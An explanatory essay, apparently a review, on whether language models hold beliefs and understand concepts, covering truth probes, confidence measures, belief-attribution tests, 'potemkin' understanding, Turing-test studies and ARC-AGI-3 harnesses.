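A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. To illustrate the use condition, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then changes the model's internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

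Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a requirement for having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because researchers would have little use for a state they had to read differently for every topic. They accept that a model without a uniform state might still track the truth piecemeal. A person's brain could do the same, and we wouldn't conclude that the person had no beliefs.

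The accuracy condition also has to allow for false beliefs, since people can have them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training data, but that is much harder to test. They instead require accuracy only on settled questions, much as someone trying to understand a foreign language might start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. Once researchers can identify a model's true beliefs, they can use the same method to look for false ones.

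### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The probes did very well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the test statements contained no negations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports tests of this method and another, both of which failed to generalise in very basic ways. On a set of common facts, adding sentences with "not" reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

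A probe could fail in this way if it had learned to detect whether two things usually go together in text. "Paris" and "capital of France" do, so it would mark both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. It would mark both "London is the capital of France" and "London is not the capital of France" as false. The probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, so on an equal mixture it would score 50 per cent, no better than chance.

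Researchers could add negations to the training set, but other properties would still be hard to separate from truth. Nearly every statement suitable for a test is also easy to check online, and a probe might detect that instead. The other method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, from Collin Burns and colleagues, looks for coherence and doesn't need labeled statements. It has the same problem, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a roughly coherent property. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

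The probes may have been measuring the wrong thing, so these failures don't show that the model had no beliefs. Later work gives weak evidence against a uniform state. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative statements. But a model could still track the truth of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" in separate ways.

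### Measuring confidence

People believe some things more strongly than others, so researchers also want to know how confident a model is. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that none of the three main methods of measuring this confidence is reliable.

One method is to ask the model for a number, but an element of chance in how it generates text affects the number it gives. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The count depends on the temperature, a setting with which the user makes the model's choices more or less random. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 and "no" with a probability of 0.2. At any other temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 this gives

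P(yes) = 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

At temperature 2, the probability of "yes" is about 0.67. The model would therefore seem 94, 80 or 67 per cent confident depending on the temperature, although its weights were the same in each case.

A researcher could avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly, but the model assigns these to tokens, not facts. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its reply may be more than 70 per cent sure, because it might also give "Platypuses" 0.25, as the start of "Platypuses are mammals". Adding up the probabilities of all the replies that mean yes would help, but the total would still only measure how likely the model is to write that platypuses are mammals. If a user asked the model to play a character who thinks platypuses are birds, the total would fall, though the model's confidence that they are mammals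 might not.

### Telling a user what she believes

Some tests measure whether a model can recognise other people's beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examines how well models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. In one task, a user might write that she believes platypuses are birds and then ask whether she believes this. The right answer is yes, even though platypuses are not birds.

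*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in 2025, covering 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For older models the figure was 38.6 per cent. The models corrected the false belief instead of confirming that the user held it. But when someone else, such as "Mary", held the false belief, accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent in the newer models and 15.5 per cent in the older ones.

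The newer models could evidently separate belief from truth when the question was about Mary, so lacking a concept of belief is a poor explanation for their mistakes about the user. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer a better explanation, which is that accuracy depends on the wording. They gave the task to ten models with public weights, including several from the recent Qwen 3.5 series, and varied the verb. With "I vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. With "I believe", the gap was 28 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on the false claims.

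Nguyen and Salim think that the models often answered whether the claim was true instead of the question they were asked. When the models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they were right on 25.1 per cent of the false claims, compared with 75.8 per cent when they did not. This was only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could therefore do most of the task when the instructions made it clear, though they still got about one in five wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

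Neither a perfect score nor a low one would show whether a model has beliefs of its own, because saying what someone else believes is a separate skill. A dog that runs to the door when it hears a car probably believes its owner is home, but few people think it has a concept of belief.

### Full attribution and instrumental knowledge

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that we can attribute beliefs to LLMs without looking inside them. As Millière and Buckner explain, their argument starts from the everyday practice of saying that someone has answered a question. People say this of LLMs easily and consistently, and they mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever argue that this justifies the description unless there is a good reason to withdraw it. They also hold that the action of answering a question makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions. So if we are justified in saying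 that Llama answered the question about platypuses, we are also justified in saying that it believes something about them.

A sceptic can reverse this argument. If answering a question requires beliefs, anyone who doubts that Llama has beliefs should also doubt that it literally answered. People also say that a satnav told them to turn left, and few of them would insist that it intended anything. Cappelen and Dever can respond that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts with LLMs. Freire and colleagues reply that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more lasting impression may just be a stronger illusion. The second reply is fair, though it shows only that the impression could be wrong. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein accept that there are strong reasons to think LLMs represent the world, but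 doubt that these representations are full beliefs, partly because a model's answers change so much from one prompt to another.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul take a middle position. In Freire and colleagues' account, they credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions, but not with the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. The new term is meant to keep readers from confusing the two. Mariel Goddu and her co-authors object that LLMs don't know anything in the human sense, and that attributing even a limited form of knowledge to them is "misguided and downright dangerous" because it makes people misjudge the technology's limits.

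The danger is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that Yildirim and Paul's claim is false. Saying that LLMs know nothing can also mislead people, because it gives them no reason to expect a model to be more reliable about platypuses than about a beetle that only three papers mention. Goddu and her co-authors have a stronger argument when they say that LLMs lack genuine beliefs and a grounded grasp of truth. If they are right, LLMs have no knowledge on any definition that requires belief. Yildirim and Paul could accept this, since they don't claim that LLMs know things in the human sense. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether useful statistical connections should be called knowledge.

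## Models that define a concept and misapply it: what do tests of understanding show?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that asking a language model to define a concept can be a poor test of whether it understands the concept. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

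The model gave a word that broke the rule, although it could state the rule and identify its own word as a violation. The researchers call such a failure a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask. Mancoridis and colleagues think that is usually enough to test a person's understanding, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which leads to predictable mistakes.

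Suppose people only ever have one of three ideas of a haiku: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct idea), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three short lines. A teacher shows a pupil a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. Only a pupil with the correct idea will say no, so the teacher needs just this question to tell whether the pupil has it. Now suppose a language model follows a rule that no person follows: the outer lines need five syllables and the middle line any odd number. It also answers no, because 8 is even, but it would wrongly accept a poem of 5, 9 and 5.

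The paper formally defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and calls the correct interpretation *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore a safe test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

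This is a good reason not to interpret a model's exam marks the way we would a student's. Experiments are needed to find out how often models go wrong in other ways.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 9 concepts from game theory, 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent). They treated a correct definition as the key test of understanding. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

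The researchers then looked at how models used the concepts they had defined correctly. In classification, a model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met some extra conditions. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. These are the percentages of wrong answers that Mancoridis and colleagues found:

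| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of the classification questions wrong, so the paper doubles the classification error rates to make guessing score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical LessWrong forum post, objects that this inflates the numbers. The post then halves the generation and editing rates too, although the paper had not doubled those.

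### Doubts about the measures

The post's better objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but their evidence is a set of examples they picked to illustrate this claim. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

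Some of the marking is also open to doubt. In the questions on biases, models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had to say whether the writer showed a particular bias. One example was naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that others are more selfish than oneself. Three psychologists labelled each case, and the majority label was treated as correct. Experts could reasonably disagree about a few paragraphs by a stranger. DeepSeek-R1 got 41 per cent of these questions wrong, but only 9 per cent of the classification questions in game theory, where the answer can be calculated.

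The generation task added conditions that had little to do with the concept. A model might have to write a slant rhyme about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a game theory payoff table in which no number appeared twice. It could therefore fail by breaking a condition while getting the concept right. Gemini and Qwen failed every game theory generation task, but each attempted nine at most.

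Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder keystone, which required a correct definition and four correct classifications. Models that passed it went on to answer ten more questions correctly in 40 per cent of cases, up from 19 per cent, which the researchers consider a modest gain. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with an 85 per cent chance of getting each question right would manage it only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

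The study's most convincing result doesn't depend on expert labels. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time, so not all language models contradict themselves this often. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a related test, in which each model marked answers to questions it had written. It disagreed with the expected mark 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers told the models to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so strict marking may explain some of the disagreement.

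### Newer models

All seven models in the table came out by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The most similar studies of later models used different tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on markets in which rival sellers choose where to set up along a line. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 37 of 135 trials and acted on it in one. GPT-5-mini acted correctly more often, in 7 to 26 per cent of trials, depending on the instructions.

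*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tests much stronger models on whether they reject flawed mechanics problems as well as solve sound ones. In one set of 20 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all of them, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 and Fable 5.1 rejected 15. Opus and Sonnet did not wrongly reject any of the 20 sound versions. On this task, the best model showed little gap between calculating and noticing that a question makes no sense, but the gap was still visible in another.

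*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that such gaps come from the way developers build and train language models. A model learns to continue both descriptions of an algorithm and records of someone carrying it out, but it learns them as separate kinds of text, so being good at one need not help with the other. This plausibly explains GPT-4o's poem. The paper goes too far in saying that a network's weights can only store patterns and cannot do symbolic computation directly. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 is a counterexample, because it calculated its answers.

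### The imitation game

Mancoridis and colleagues marked models against a standard, whereas Turing had proposed letting people judge. In the game he described in 1950, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

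Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's imitation game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, without the persona instructions, 21 per cent of the time.

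Guessing would have given a score of 50 per cent, so a score of 73 per cent means that interrogators noticed a difference between the two and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The last two scores are stronger evidence against using the game as a test of understanding. GPT-4o can summarise a contract or correct code, while ELIZA mostly turns a user's sentences back into questions, yet they did about equally well. The game measures how human a program seems, and a program can seem less human because it knows too much or writes too neatly.

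In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported that a model had also passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is so small that these results would not be surprising even if judges were right twice as often as wrong in the long run.

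Block's hypothetical lookup machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation of a given length, could pass any test of this kind. Real models are too small to work that way, so passing is some evidence of flexible processing, but five minutes of small talk requires little flexibility.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. A player has to act, watch what changes, and work out both how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The benchmark doesn't reward resemblance to people. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a preview version had six games of eight to ten levels, and each level introduced something new.

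The preview ranked programs by the levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. It allowed up to 96,000 steps in one game, enough for a lot of blind trial and error. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) explains that the released version compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people need. The Foundation had said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it wanted to formally compare how efficiently people and machines learn. It moved to games partly because developers can aim their training data at a fixed set of puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes.

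The Foundation designed the games to be easy for people and hard for machines. But *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* notes that by October 2026 researchers had built harnesses that do well on the public games. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and passes back its moves, and it may also control how much of the earlier play remains available to the model. Suppose a model wins far more levels with a harness that keeps notes on earlier levels than with one that discards them.

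The weights would be the same in both cases, so each score would describe a model together with its harness, the software around it. The harness without notes arguably put the model at an unfair disadvantage, because a person remembers the previous level without help. A compatible argument is that the other score was partly due to the harness, because the notes supplied some of the memory. Comparisons between models should use the same harness for all of them, while a test of what the whole product can learn should be run on the product.

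It matters more whether a harness contains any information about the games. General rules for keeping and discarding notes don't tell a player how to win. But anyone who builds a harness for the public games can study those games in advance, and if they add hints that suit them, the builder has done some of the learning. Games that nobody outside the Foundation has seen are a better test.

### Competence and performance

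Linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from her use of it on a given occasion (performance). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions that memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue can hide a speaker's competence. A harness that discards earlier levels could hide a model's ability in the same way. GPT-4o's rhyme may also have been a slip, since the model had all the information it needed but didn't use it when choosing the word. A person writing in a hurry might make the same slip and correct it when rereading the poem.

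Good performance can also mislead. The Winograd test consists of sentences that seem to require common sense. In one example, a tree has fallen through a roof, and someone has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The reader must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* explains that a model can often answer from word statistics, because people write about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees.

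A correct explanation does not always make a correct answer better evidence of understanding. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined how often the steps that models write down are necessary for their answers. The steps were necessary less than 18 per cent of the time for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. For DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to reason, they were necessary over 90 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems. Unnecessary steps are no evidence of how a model reached its answer, though the answer need not be a lucky guess, since a person may also see an answer at once and justify it afterwards.

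*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether answers come from knowledge of certain properties, such as what words mean. If they do, the answers should change when those properties change and stay the same when only other properties change. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still gave the same answer, though she could see the popcorn.

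Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann report that a later study by Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story said explicitly that the woman could see inside the container. The model had apparently failed to infer this from the container's transparency, rather than failed to represent a belief. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer models that reason in writing were completely wrong on only two kinds of modified story.

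A model that reliably predicts another agent's beliefs may still not act on those predictions. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) point out that answering questions about another agent well doesn't imply adapting well to that agent, or vice versa. Some models had trouble even with very simple partners.

### When people fail too

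A common reply to these failures is that people also fail when a problem is reworded. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over A and 7, but most people choose wrongly, often picking A and 4. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a puzzle with the same logic about whether people drinking beer were old enough, and roughly three-quarters solved it.

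A person can fail one version of a problem and still have the ability that another version brings out, and the same may be true of a model. But the comparison can't show that a model has the ability. The students may equally have learned a rule about drinking and understood little logic. Their mistakes were also regular, since people tend to pick the same wrong card, and Mancoridis and colleagues assume this regularity in people. To answer them, someone would have to give people and models the same questions and find that they make the same kinds of mistake.

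### Ability, inner model or explanation

How much a potemkin matters depends on what understanding is. If understanding is an ability or a set of abilities, behaviour is direct evidence of it. On that view, GPT-4o partly understood the ABAB rhyme scheme, because it could explain the scheme and check a rhyme but could not reliably write one. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives a reason to accept such partial verdicts. A child who says that gravity keeps the Earth going round the Sun may count as understanding why the Earth orbits in a classroom but not in a university seminar, because the standard differs even though the child's grasp is the same. Block's machine is a difficulty for this account because it has every conversational ability one could ask for but seems to lack understanding.

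Someone who thinks understanding requires an inner model will treat the poem as a clue and look inside the network, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. If they found a state that marks "out" as the word to rhyme with, and changing that state changed the word the network outputs, then GPT-4o would have represented the rhyme scheme but failed to apply it. If there were no such state, its definition would probably be just something it had learned to repeat.

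Other philosophers say that understanding why something is so requires having an explanation of it. In an example Wei uses, a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire may know this but be unable to say how wiring causes fires. Gupta and Pruthi apply a similar idea to proofs. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in a particular order, as well as whether each step is valid. Someone who understands a proof can pick out the crucial step, say why it was natural to try it, and outline the whole proof. A machine that has written a correct proof may be unable to do these things, and an examiner can find out by asking it to.

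Language models are good at producing explanations, which is a problem for this view. GPT-4o, for example, explained the rhyme scheme without error. A defender of the view therefore has to require that the explanation also guide what the model does. Evidence about whether written steps are necessary then becomes relevant.

A related view treats understanding as compression, or having something compact from which one can recover many facts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes concepts as small sets of principles that let someone produce or recognise many instances. The network that added modulo 113 fits this view well, because its five dials replaced a whole table of sums. GPT-4o could write down the equally compact rule for an ABAB rhyme scheme, but it did not use that rule when it produced the word "soft".
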